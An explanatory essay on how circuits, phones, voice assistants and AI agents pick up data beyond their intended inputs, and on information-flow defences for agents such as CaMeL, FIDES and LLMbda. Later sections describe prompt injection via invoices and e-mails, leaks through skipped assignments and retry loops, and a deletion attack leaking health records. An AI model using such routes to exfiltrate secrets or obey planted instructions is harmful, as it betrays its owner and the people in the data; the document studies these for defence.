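Here $a$ is the average strength of the output and $f$ its average frequency, taken from 20 readings over two milliseconds. $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies in those readings, and $k$ is a constant. The first term rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell added it because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search needed some reward for a first step towards oscillation. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target.

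A circuit scored only $a$ at 60 Hz or below. British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz, and its hum could have been mistaken for an oscillation. The experimenters had therefore anticipated and excluded one outside signal that might contaminate the result.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating properly. An oscilloscope, which displays a voltage as it changes, showed weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Two milliseconds is only 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a signal could hold steady long enough to score well and drift soon afterwards. The researchers concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

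A circuit needs an aerial and a very high input resistance to pick up radio signals. The board's copper tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch provided the resistance. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came close and fell if that person was earthed. This is good evidence that the circuits responded to electrical conditions around them. The evidence that the signals came from the computers is less direct. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals, and they don't report testing the circuits with the computers switched off.

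The tracks were a sensor by the definition above, because their voltage varied with the radio waves in the room and that variation determined the output. Layzell told Salon (*When machines breed*, 2004) that he reacted much as he would to a child who solves a common problem in an original way.

Outside influences other than radio also affected the circuits. Some earlier circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to earth, which made the researchers' measuring instrument part of the circuit. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Despite heavy filtering of the power supply, they were sensitive to tiny disturbances in their supply voltage. This sensitivity was also an unintended sensor, though it did not benefit the circuits.

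### Thompson's chip

A few years earlier, Thompson had run a similar search on a commercial chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1996). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The task would have been easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times shorter than the periods of the tones. The search could use 100 cells in one corner of the chip and ran for 5,000 generations, over two to three weeks. The final circuit appeared to work perfectly.

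To find out how, Thompson froze cells at constant values, checked whether the circuit still worked, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so on the circuit diagram they could not have affected it, yet freezing one of them severely degraded performance. He suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic fields, but did not establish which.

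Temperature reached the circuit from outside the chip, whereas the unconnected cells are an unintended channel within it. The circuit worked across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the circuit's response shifted and brief errors appeared in the output. The circuit could measure time only through the physical behaviour of its parts, which changes with temperature.

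The best circuit also depended on its exact place on the chip. When Thompson loaded it into a different corner, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations restored perfect performance. He proposed running future searches on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly on the others. He was not certain this would work, since no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

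### What carries over to software agents

The selection process is the part of the experiment that applies most directly to AI systems. Layzell's computer scored a circuit's output, not how the circuit produced it, so a circuit that acted as a radio could score well. A grader that checks only the invoice total has the same weakness. The circuits are an especially clear case because nobody would think they understood the task and chose to cheat, whereas people can argue about whether a language model did.

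Excluding only the signal an experimenter has thought of is also risky in both settings. The 60 Hz threshold kept out mains hum but not radio, much as a rule about the payroll file doesn't cover a salary that someone says aloud.

The way the circuits gained a *new* sensor carries over much less well to language models. Bird and Layzell argue that a device can form a new sensor only if it is in the physical world, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of physical influence. A language model on an ordinary computer fails the second condition, because training changes the numbers in the model but not the computer's wiring. Digital chips also push every signal to on or off, so a faint voltage from a radio wave normally disappears before it can change a result.

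*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) draws on Peter Cariani's classification of adaptive devices. Some devices learn new ways of using a fixed set of sensors, as a writer forms new words from a fixed alphabet. Others change their physical structure and so gain new sensors, which is like adding letters to the alphabet. A software agent is the first kind of device, and the evolved radio is the second.

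But a modern laptop or phone may have microphones, cameras, radio chips, motion sensors and clocks, and an agent that can write code can combine their readings in ways no designer considered. For example, it could time a download to infer what an earlier run fetched. The hardware therefore limits what the agent can sense, but a list of that hardware is a poor guide to what the agent can learn. An agent that could wire up laboratory equipment or fit parts to a robot would be closer to the case of Layzell's board, because it could also change the hardware.

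### Motion sensors that pick up speech

Apps use a phone's accelerometer, which measures acceleration, and its gyroscope, which measures rotation, for tasks such as steering games. Both sensors also respond to vibration, and a loudspeaker playing a voice vibrates whatever it is attached to.

Early results were modest. *AccEar* (2022) summarises an experiment in which researchers placed a phone and a loudspeaker on the same solid surface and used only the gyroscope readings to identify who was speaking and recover some information about the speech. Other researchers argued that speech travelling through the air was too weak to affect a phone's motion sensors. According to the 2021 survey, gyroscopes usually took readings too slowly to capture intelligible words, but the readings could reveal details such as the speaker's gender.

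The rate matters because a sensor that takes $r$ readings a second can represent vibrations only up to $r/2$. Faster vibrations still appear in the data, but disguised as slower ones. A tone of frequency $f$ shows up at

$$|f - nr|$$

where $n$ is the whole number that makes the result smallest. At 200 readings a second, tones of 170 Hz and 230 Hz both appear at 30 Hz, so nobody can tell them apart. Both are ordinary pitches for a speaking voice. At 1,000 readings a second, they stay separate.

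As a defence, Google has limited apps to 200 sensor readings a second by default since Android 12. An app can declare a permission to exceed this cap, which may attract scrutiny from Google's app store, but the user isn't asked to approve it. If the user turns off microphone access for the whole device, the cap applies even to apps with the permission.

Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Profiling to Parameterization*, tested how much speech an app could recover from accelerometer readings if it requested the higher sampling rate. They trained a speech recogniser entirely on simulated vibrations and tested it on phones that had supplied no training data. It identified an average of 46.3% of the words in continuous speech, and 67.7% at best. An earlier system identified 5.1% when it had no training data from the target phone. The result covers only speech played through the phone's own loudspeaker,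 such as a speakerphone call or voice message, and not people talking in the room. The researchers expect much weaker signals from headphones or the earpiece.

The same three researchers then found a gap in the defence. A phone's camera needs fast gyroscope readings to correct for shaky hands, and the camera software can pass those readings to the app along with information about each frame. In *Your Camera Can Hear You*, Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) examined 50 Android phones released between 2020 and 2026. On 37 of them, an app with camera permission received gyroscope data this way. On 26, the data came faster than the 200-per-second cap, and six recent models delivered 800 to 1,000 readings a second.

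The cap covered one route to the gyroscope, but apps could also reach it through the camera. On phones that supported the fast readings, turning off the microphone switch did not slow those readings. Turning off the camera switch replaced the pictures with blank frames, but the gyroscope data continued. A user who had turned off both had good reason to think that an app could not capture images or sound. Both switches work in software, so they do not disconnect the camera or microphone as a hardware switch would.

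A recogniser trained only on simulations used this data to identify an average of 52.1% of the words played through the six fastest phones. The figure fell to 32.4% when the researchers reduced the rate to between 400 and 499 readings a second, and to 2.3% at 200. The cap therefore appears effective against this form of eavesdropping if it applies to every route. The researchers set out to recover speech, and their results are not evidence that any app on the market does so.

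Limiting motion sensors to 200 readings per second may not protect people who wear earphones that contain them. *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) reports that such earphones can pick up the wearer's voice through vibrations of the skull and ear canal. In one study it covers, researchers could still infer speech, identity and gender at 200 readings per second. A rate that is safe for one device may be too high for another that has better physical contact with the person speaking.

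Suppose the owner installs an agent on her phone and lets it use the camera to photograph paper invoices. On one of the 26 phones, the app would also receive frequent gyroscope readings. The agent would sense speech through the gyroscope only if software decoded those readings and the result affected what the agent did. But someone reviewing the app's permissions would find no mention of sound.

### Voice assistants that wake by accident

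A voice assistant's microphone is installed deliberately, but for a limited purpose. The device listens constantly for its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". Until it detects the word, sound in the room is an intended input only for deciding whether to wake. After that, the user's request is also an intended input. When the device mistakes another sound for the wake word, it can treat ordinary conversation as a request.

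The best-known measurements come from *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020). The researchers played 134 hours of television to smart speakers running four different assistants, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. Cameras recorded when a speaker lit up, and the researchers checked the subtitles to see whether anyone had said the wake word.

The worst combination of speaker, wake word and programme produced 0.95 accidental activations an hour. The speaker with the most accidental activations overall had 54 separate ones across the American playings, about one for every two and a half hours of material. These figures replace preliminary ones that Dubois and colleagues had published on their website. On some devices, one activation in ten lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to capture something private.

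The speakers usually transmitted the recordings. Amazon and Google let users see a log of stored activations, and the log agreed with the cameras in more than 96% of cases. Most accidental activations did not recur reliably when the researchers replayed the same audio, so users could not easily learn which phrases to avoid. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) also measured accidental activations, using light sensors to detect when 11 speakers lit up.

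Television dialogue is a convenient substitute for household conversation, but it includes many more voices than most homes do. The assistants have also changed since 2020, so neither study provides a current rate.

Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), who work for Samsung's American research arm, call accidental activation a persistent challenge in *Not All Speech Is Intent*. They collected 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, 1,309 of them unintentional. That proportion reflects how they assembled the dataset, not the failure rate in people's homes.

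A second check, which runs after the device has woken and transcribed the speech, learns from how users react, for example when someone says "stop" or ignores the reply. In tests at one setting, the original classifier let through 74.6% of unintentional activations, and the new layer reduced this to 59.3%. It also cut wrongful rejections from 3% to 2% among requests with clear audio. At a more aggressive setting, the new layer let through more unintentional activations than the original, 56.8% against 44.7%, but rejected fewer real requests. The layer had also learned from some of the test cases, which may make the results look better than they should.

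The system uses background noise, the app in use, the session history and the device's movement to decide whether a person meant to address the device, so it needs extra data to work out which data it was meant to use. The check runs after transcription, so it can stop the assistant from acting on a private conversation but not from transcribing it.

Users sued both Apple and Google over accidental recordings. In the Apple case, they alleged that the assistant Siri had recorded them without a command and that human contractors had listened to some of the recordings. Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reports that a federal judge gave final approval to a $95 million settlement on 4 September 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California amended the order later that month, and *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) covers private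 communications that Apple obtained or shared through unintended activations between September 2014 and the end of 2024. According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025), users could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices, and Apple admitted no wrongdoing.

The Google case ended on 13 October 2026, when the same court approved a $68 million settlement. National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!* gives the estimated payments as $18 to $56 for people who bought a Google device and $2 to $10 for those whose conversations the assistant had recorded by mistake or passed to outside reviewers. By the end of September, people had submitted about 1.49 million claims. Thubron notes in *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit* that Google denied wrongdoing throughout.

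Both companies settled, so neither case established that the accidental recordings were illegal. The number of claims also doesn't measure how often the devices activated by mistake, because anyone who had bought a Google device during the period could file one.

### Screens, glasses and robots

An agent that operates a computer through its screen takes a screenshot, decides where to click, and then takes another screenshot. Each one can include everything on display. If the owner asks the agent to enter invoices into an accounting program and a message about an employee's sick leave appears in the corner of the screen, the message enters the agent's context along with the invoice.

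This is likely to happen even if each message is brief. Suppose ten notifications arrive every hour and each stays on screen for five seconds. A picture taken at a random moment has about a 1.4% chance of including one. Over 50 pictures, if the moments are independent, the chance of capturing at least one is

$$1 - 0.986^{50} \approx 50\%$$

The agent can see private information without looking for it or opening anything. The owner could prevent most of this by silencing notifications or by using software that crops each screenshot to the accounting window before the model receives it. Cropping works because someone can specify in advance which part of the screen the task needs.

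It is hard to restrict a camera worn on a person's face to its intended input. When someone asks AI glasses to translate a menu, the camera may also capture the people at the next table and the bank card beside the plate. A robot that tidies a room has to see the floor and the furniture, and it can't tell whether a sheet of paper is rubbish without looking at it. In both cases the sensor is working as intended, but it captures more than the task needs because other things are in view. Software could blur faces or discard each image after use, but it has to receive the whole image first.

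People nearby may not know this is happening. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025) warns that adding cameras to smart devices creates a risk of inadvertent video recording, and reports that users are generally confused about when even a smart speaker is recording. The owner can decide what her own screen displays, but the diners at the next table did not set the task and have no say in what its intended input includes.

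### Permitted data that says more than intended

Even a perfectly cropped picture may reveal more than the person who supplied it expected. Researchers have built models that infer a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, and others that infer a photograph's location. In both cases, the model has permission to read the image and reads nothing else. As with the payroll bureau's invoice, people could disagree about whether the model has stayed within its intended input.

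One answer is that the model stayed within its limit, because the image was its only source of data about the case. The model also used general knowledge from training, such as what road signs look like in different countries, but that knowledge isn't data about this photograph. If using it broke the limit, so would an agent's use of its knowledge of English to read an invoice.

Information theory supports this answer. Let $F$ be the fact in question, $X$ the permitted data and $Y$ the model's output. If the model computes $Y$ from $X$ and nothing else about the case, then

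$$I(F;Y) \le I(F;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This result is known as the data-processing inequality. No model, however capable, can extract more about the patient from an X-ray than the X-ray carries. If a model infers race accurately, then the information was in the image when the hospital supplied it. The hospital may not have known, but the model did not fetch it from anywhere else.

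The opposite answer is that the model has left its intended input, because people grant access based on what they think the data will reveal. An app that reads the accelerometer at a permitted rate breaks no access rule, so by the first answer it stays within its inputs even when it uses the readings to transcribe a phone call. Most people would call that eavesdropping, because they agreed to share the phone's movements and would have refused if they had known the app could recover their conversation.

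The same reasoning applies to the X-ray. Suppose a hospital removes the race field from its records so that a diagnostic model cannot use it. If the model can infer race from the image, it may still treat two patients differently because of race, and a log of the files it opened would look as the hospital intended. To find out, someone would have to study how the diagnoses depend on the image.

It is hard to know where to draw the line under the second answer, because almost any data changes the odds of something else. A palm tree in a photograph makes some countries likelier than others, and the number of employees with building passes gives a rough idea of the wage bill. If a photograph could have come from any of 1,000 towns and a model narrows it down to ten, the model has gained about 6.6 of the 10 bits needed to identify the town. People could reasonably disagree about whether it has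 learned the location. A limit on sources avoids this problem, because whether the agent opened a file is a yes-or-no question.

The first answer is therefore better for auditing which data a system used, and the second for deciding whether the people described in the data got the protection they expected. Someone who cares about both needs to limit both what data the system may use and what it may learn. The limit on learning has to name the protected fact, such as where somebody took a photograph, because nobody can enforce a ban on learning anything unexpected.

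Permissions can't stop a system from using a fact that its permitted data reveals. Even if the system is barred from reporting the fact, it can still use it, so the owner may have to remove the information before the system receives the data. Android's cap on sensor sampling rates does this for speech. Slower readings are still adequate for many games, but far fewer words can be recovered from them. This method works well when the task and the protected fact depend on different parts of the data. Before removing the details that reveal race from an X-ray, a hospital would have to find out whether doctors need them for the diagnosis.

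## Noninterference: an exact test of staying within inputs

An access log can show that the invoice agent opened the payroll file, but not whether the wages in it changed the agent's answer. The owner could test this by rerunning the agent with the same twelve invoices and a different payroll file to see whether it behaves differently. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formalized this idea in 1982 and called it *noninterference*. They were writing about computers with several users, and required that nothing one group did could change what another group saw.

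An agent's output can vary between runs even when its data stays the same, so the condition has to compare probabilities. Let $x$ be the intended input, and let $y$ and $y'$ be any two versions of the outside data. The agent satisfies noninterference if, for every possible output,

$$P(\text{output} \mid x, y) = P(\text{output} \mid x, y')$$

If the agent approves a payment in 90% of runs with one payroll file, it must approve that payment in 90% of runs with any other.

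Someone has to decide what counts as output. If the test checks only the reported total, an agent could put wage figures into a web search and still pass. A stricter test would also check every file the agent writes and every message it sends.

The tester also has to decide what to vary. A supplier's injected line is part of an invoice, so it belongs to $x$, and the condition as written lets it change the agent's actions. To rule out prompt injection, the tester would treat the text of the invoices as $y$ and require the agent to choose the same actions however that text varies.

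### Influence and access

An agent that opens the payroll file and ignores it can satisfy noninterference, because its output would be the same with any other payroll file. An agent can also violate noninterference without opening the file, for example if a large payroll file leaves too little disk space for the agent to save its report.

Whether reading a file is harmless can also depend on where the model runs. If the laptop sends the agent's context to a model on another company's servers, that request is an output, and its contents depend on any payroll data in the context. The agent then violates noninterference just by reading the file, even if the owner sees the same answer.

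Noninterference is an exact version of a limit on sources, and it judges each source by its effect on the output. An agent that works out the wage bill from the payroll bureau's invoice passes, because that invoice is part of the permitted input $x$. If the owner's rule is that the agent must never open the payroll file, the owner needs to check the access log instead.

### Why one run cannot settle it

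Noninterference is about how runs compare with one another, so a single run can't show whether it holds. Suppose a log shows that the agent opened the payroll file and then approved a payment. Nobody can tell from that log whether the agent would have refused the payment if the file had been different. By contrast, "the agent never opens the payroll file" is a property of each individual run, so one bad run refutes it. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named properties of a whole set of runs *hyperproperties*.

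If a system has no randomness, two runs that differ only in outside data and give different outputs refute noninterference. With an agent that samples its output, even that proves nothing, since the same payroll file might have led to both outputs. The tester has to compare frequencies. Say the agent approves the payment in 90 of 100 runs with one payroll file and in 60 of 100 with another. The difference is 0.30. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is

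$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.057$$

The difference is therefore about 5 standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly once in a million such tests. The payroll file almost certainly influenced the agent, if nothing else differed between the two sets of runs. If the tester finished all the runs with one file before starting on the other, and the provider updated the model in between, the update could have caused the difference. Alternating the two files avoids this.

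Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the agent had approved the payment in 90 of 100 runs with each file, the true approval rates could still differ by about 8 percentage points. The test also covers only the pair of files tried. An agent that refuses payments whenever monthly wages exceed £100,000 would behave the same with payrolls of £92,000 and £95,000, so a test with those files would not reveal the rule.

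### How small leaks add up

Even if outside data has only a small influence on each output, a series of outputs can reveal it. Suppose a staffing agency supplies the firm with a temporary worker, and the invoice agent disputes any bill that works out higher than the salary of the firm's own employee in the same job. The agency knows that this salary falls into one of 128 bands, each £1,000 wide. It sends a bill equivalent to the midpoint of the range and learns from the response which half contains the salary. Each further bill halves the range again, so seven responses identify the band, since $2^7 = 128$.

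Random answers leak information more slowly. In the payment example, someone who thought the two payroll files equally likely and saw one approval would raise the probability of the first file from 50% to only 60% ($0.9/(0.9 + 0.6)$). After 100 runs, they could be almost certain which file was used. A limit on leakage per run therefore offers little protection unless the number of runs is also limited.

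### Tracking labels

Software that supervises an agent monitors one run at a time, so it can't compare frequencies across runs. It can instead enforce a stricter rule that requires checking only one run. *Information-flow control* labels data by source or secrecy, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and blocks flows that the labels forbid.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label data for secrecy and for trust. Anything derived from both secret and public data is secret, and anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A finer secrecy label lists who may read the data, and derived data keeps only the readers that all its sources share. Suppose a business owner and her accountant may read the payroll file, and they and a supplier may read an invoice. A report based on both documents may then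 go only to the owner and the accountant.

Before each tool call, the supervising software checks these labels against a policy. Under one policy, a tool with serious effects, such as one that makes payments, runs only if the decision to call it is based on trusted data. Under another, a tool may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The tracker can't detect which parts of the context the model used, so Costa and colleagues label each response with the combined labels of everything the model received. This is safe but strict. Once the payroll file enters the context, everything the model writes counts as secret, even if the model didn't use the file. The tracker therefore blocks some runs of agents that satisfy noninterference.

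### A leak through an instruction that never ran

A simple tracker can miss a leak even in a three-line program, although ordinary code seems easier to track than a language model because a tracker can follow each variable separately. Let $s$ be a secret that is either true or false, and let $a$ and $b$ both start as true and public. The program sets $a$ to false if $s$ is true, then sets $b$ to false if $a$ is still true, and then outputs $b$. The tracker labels a variable as secret when the program changes it in a branch that depends on a secret.

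| Step | When $s$ is true | When $s$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| If $s$, set $a$ to false | $a$ becomes false and secret | Skipped, so $a$ stays true and public |
| If $a$, set $b$ to false | Skipped, so $b$ stays true and public | $b$ becomes false and stays public |
| Output $b$ | True, with a public label | False, with a public label |

In both cases $b$ ends up equal to $s$ but is labeled public. When $s$ is true, the information reaches $b$ because an assignment did not happen, and the tracker labels only assignments that happen.

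Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, trace this example to Fenton (1974) and note that Denning later rewrote it as conventional code. They found the same flaw in CaMeL, a system in which a language model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. Their example program e-mails an outsider only if a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL would block the e-mail if the program tested the balance directly, but allows it when the program first passes the result through a skipped assignment. To exploit this, an attacker would have to get such code into the program, which CaMeL's model writes before the system reads any untrusted data.

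One remedy is to stop the program whenever a branch that depends on a secret tries to change a public variable. The program above would then stop at its first line when $s$ is true, and finish and output false when $s$ is false, so anyone who can see whether it finished still learns $s$.

Most information-flow systems accept this remaining leak. They aim for *termination-insensitive* noninterference, which lets secrets affect whether a program finishes but nothing else. Garby and colleagues define a version for random programs. Let $p_o$ and $p'_o$ be the probabilities that a program finishes with output $o$ under two different secrets. The condition is equivalent to

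$$\sum_o \max(p_o, p'_o) \le 1$$

Suppose an agent approves a payment with probability 0.5, rejects it with probability 0.3 and otherwise fails to finish. With another payroll file, it approves with probability 0.4 and rejects with probability 0.5. The larger probabilities for each outcome add up to $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so the agent passes, because different chances of failing to finish could explain the whole difference. The agent that approved payments at rates of 0.9 and 0.6 always finished, so its rejection rates were 0.1 and 0.4. It fails because $0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3$, which is more than 1. For programs that always finish, the condition is the same as exact noninterference.

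The leak becomes serious if something outside the program keeps restarting it. CaMeL runs its checked programs inside a retry loop that its tracker does not cover. A secret can affect whether the policy blocks an attempt, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time, just as the staffing agency learned a salary from seven bills. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce the risk, but Garby and colleagues note that this gives no formal guarantee. In their agent, Randori, the model corrects its program using invented data, and only the finished program runs with the real tools.

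*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. A model writes programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject a forbidden action before the program runs. The guarantee requires the developer to write the surrounding software, including the retry logic, in Haskell too.

A checker can also analyze a whole program before it runs, including branches that a particular run would skip. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the model write a complete plan, then checks what every step could depend on before any tool runs. It doesn't let the model revise a rejected plan, so an attacker can't use repeated rejections to find one that passes.

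### CaMeL, FIDES and LLMbda

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program to fulfil it, but never receives untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, but can't call tools. For the invoices, the privileged model might write a program that opens each file, uses the quarantined model to extract the amount and adds up the results. An instruction hidden in an invoice could make the quarantined model return a wrong amount, but could not add a step to the program. According to Girrens and Wang, CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against a separate policy for each tool.

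FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model summarise it. It can also inspect the contents, but then its context takes on the variable's label and it loses access to some tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies this choice as the main difference from CaMeL, whose plan cannot depend on results that arrive during the run.

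LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for writing agents. Each value and each conversation with a model has a label. A programmer can copy or clear a conversation to keep untrusted text away from later steps, so the language can express CaMeL's division of labour as well as many other designs. If a model writes code during a run, that code starts with the label of the conversation that produced it.

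| System | What its designers proved | What its protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No general theorem about information flow, according to Garby and colleagues | A correct interpreter and a correct policy for each tool |
| FIDES | Secret data does not flow directly into public places (*explicit secrecy*) | Correct labels, trustworthy tool descriptions and, for the proof, a model without randomness |
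| LLMbda | Termination-insensitive noninterference for every program in the language, random ones included | Correct labels and checks in the tools, with all data sources inside the program |

Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference. It requires that repeating the exact steps of one run with different secret data produce the same public output, but it allows the secret to determine which steps the agent takes. The invoice agent could satisfy it while approving a payment with one payroll file and rejecting the same payment with another. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because full noninterference would, in effect, forbid the agent from calling any tool that might write public data after calling any tool that might read secrets.

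*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaks information through an agent's choices. The attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented entries about someone's health and asks the agent to delete those that don't match its records. The agent never writes down a secret, but the remaining entries show the attacker which ones were true.

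LLMbda's theorem is stronger, and its designers checked it in the proof assistant Lean. It covers programs written in LLMbda, including those a model writes during a run. The theorem does not model the outside services that a real agent exchanges data with, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Where FIDES makes its checks

In the algorithm in the FIDES paper, the language model only proposes a tool call. Ordinary code then compares the labels with the policy and runs the tool only if the check succeeds, so a deceived model can't get a forbidden call through. Shim and colleagues contradict the paper when they state that the model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, which would leave FIDES open to attacks that confuse the model.

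Microsoft has since released FIDES as an experimental feature of its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the surrounding software controls which of the model's chosen actions are carried out.

The model still affects how much work gets done, since it decides when to inspect a variable and so when to give up access to some tools. Shim and colleagues are also right to worry about leaks through an agent's choices, because explicit secrecy does not rule them out. They did not test FIDES, and whether it would block their deletion attack depends on the policy, particularly on whether the policy treats a deletion from a shared page as sending data.

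A more practical weakness is that someone has to supply the labels. Microsoft's release treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the owner added a payroll reader and forgot to label its results, the software would let the wages go to anyone. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously marks such data as unknown. If a later check depends on the missing label and no approved procedure can supply it, the check fails.

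### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark measures whether an agent can complete ordinary tasks while somebody tries to hijack it. It simulates office work, travel booking, banking and workplace messaging. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and plants an instruction in data the agent will read, such as a file or an e-mail. Programs check whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. An agent's usefulness is the share of user tasks it completes.

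Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the banking part, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks. They ran each of the 144 combinations three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. The attack succeeded in two runs, both of the same combination, in which the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

Only a third of those runs tested the label checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so writing the program before reading untrusted data was enough to stop it. Attacks succeeded in about 0.5% of the 423 runs from the other 47 combinations. Even with CaMeL's policy checks switched off, only 5 attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs. The attack results are therefore weak evidence about how much label checks add.

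The checks' effect on usefulness is clearer. With no attacker present and its checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 using MiMo-v2.5. With its checks on, it completed 18 of 48 with either model, a drop of almost half. Randori, whose checks are always on, completed 36 and 31 with the same two models. But this part of the benchmark has only 16 different tasks, and the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the model mark some untrusted data as trusted, so some of its advantage may come from looser rules.

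Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, an older model. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence, 21 against FIDES with its checks off, and none against FIDES with its checks on. This is further evidence that its protection comes from the checks and not from the model. But the researchers had labelled as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used. The experiment is therefore a clean test of enforcement, and doesn't show how well FIDES would work with labels from people who don't know where attacks will come from.

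FIDES with its checks on completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the undefended agent. Other designs show similar drops in performance. In SPA, turning on information-flow control cut usefulness on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. Garby and colleagues report that the number of messaging tasks completed with the Haskell approach fell from 15 of 21 to 8.

Part of this loss is unavoidable, because many ordinary tasks depend on untrusted data. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent usually needs the account number printed on it, and a dishonest supplier could have put any number there. A policy that lets only trusted data determine where money goes would block the payment. The owner could avoid this by keeping her own list of suppliers' account numbers, but she would have to update it for every new supplier.

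### Releasing data on purpose

Some tasks require the output to depend on protected data. If the owner asks the agent to check the payroll bureau's fee against actual wages, an agent that satisfied noninterference could not do it, because its answer could not depend on the payroll file. She wants the answer to reveal whether the fee is correct and nothing else about the wages.

A weaker condition expresses this. Let $r(y)$ be the fact that she agrees to release. The agent must satisfy

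$$P(\text{output} \mid x, y) = P(\text{output} \mid x, y') \quad \text{whenever } r(y) = r(y')$$

Wage bills of £80,000 and £100,000 both make the £1,840 fee wrong, so the agent must respond to both the same way. If it also reported how far off the fee was, it would fail the test.

Security researchers call releasing secret data *declassification* and treating untrusted data as trusted *endorsement*. In the FIDES design, a policy can make an exception for answers with few possible values, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which leaves little room for a secret or an injected instruction. But FIDES labels record the type of answer, not the number of answers. The paper's rule for combining labels gives a context with seven yes-or-no answers the same label as a context with one, although seven are enough to identify a salary band. Costa and colleagues did not use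 these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests.

In LLMbda, each endorsement is a visible instruction in the program, so a reviewer can find it. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the protection of secrets. An endorsement can still let an attacker influence the agent's actions, and both successful attacks on Randori relied on one. When the researchers removed the model's ability to endorse data, the attack failed, but MiMo-v2.5 completed only 26 of 48 runs, down from 31.

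A person can make these decisions instead. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an e-mail with ten tasks, each of which needs a tool that accepts only trusted instructions. The user could approve each action or endorse the e-mail once. Endorsing it saves nine interruptions, but if the user overlooks an injected line, the agent can act on it without asking. The researchers left out a similar option for declassifying data because whether to release private information depends so much on the situation. APPA is stricter and ties each approval to one exact tool call. Kravchenko and colleagues describe the result as authorised and audited release rather than general noninterference.

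In FlowSeal, a system by Shim and colleagues, ordinary code intercepts each outgoing message and, when necessary, asks a separate language model to decide whether the message reveals anything from the protected records. Across their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. Their three attacks had extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the items from an agent defended only by a carefully written prompt. But FlowSeal's proof excludes cases where the separate model wrongly approves a release, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model's judgement.

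### Timing

Even an exact proof covers only the outputs its definition includes. Suppose the agent gives the same answer with either of two payroll files but takes 40 seconds with one and 90 seconds with the other. A supplier who can time the reply learns something about the payroll. Costa and colleagues state that their model excludes timing and network message length, and Kravchenko and colleagues also exclude timing. LLMbda's theorem compares final results and conversations, so it doesn't cover running time either.

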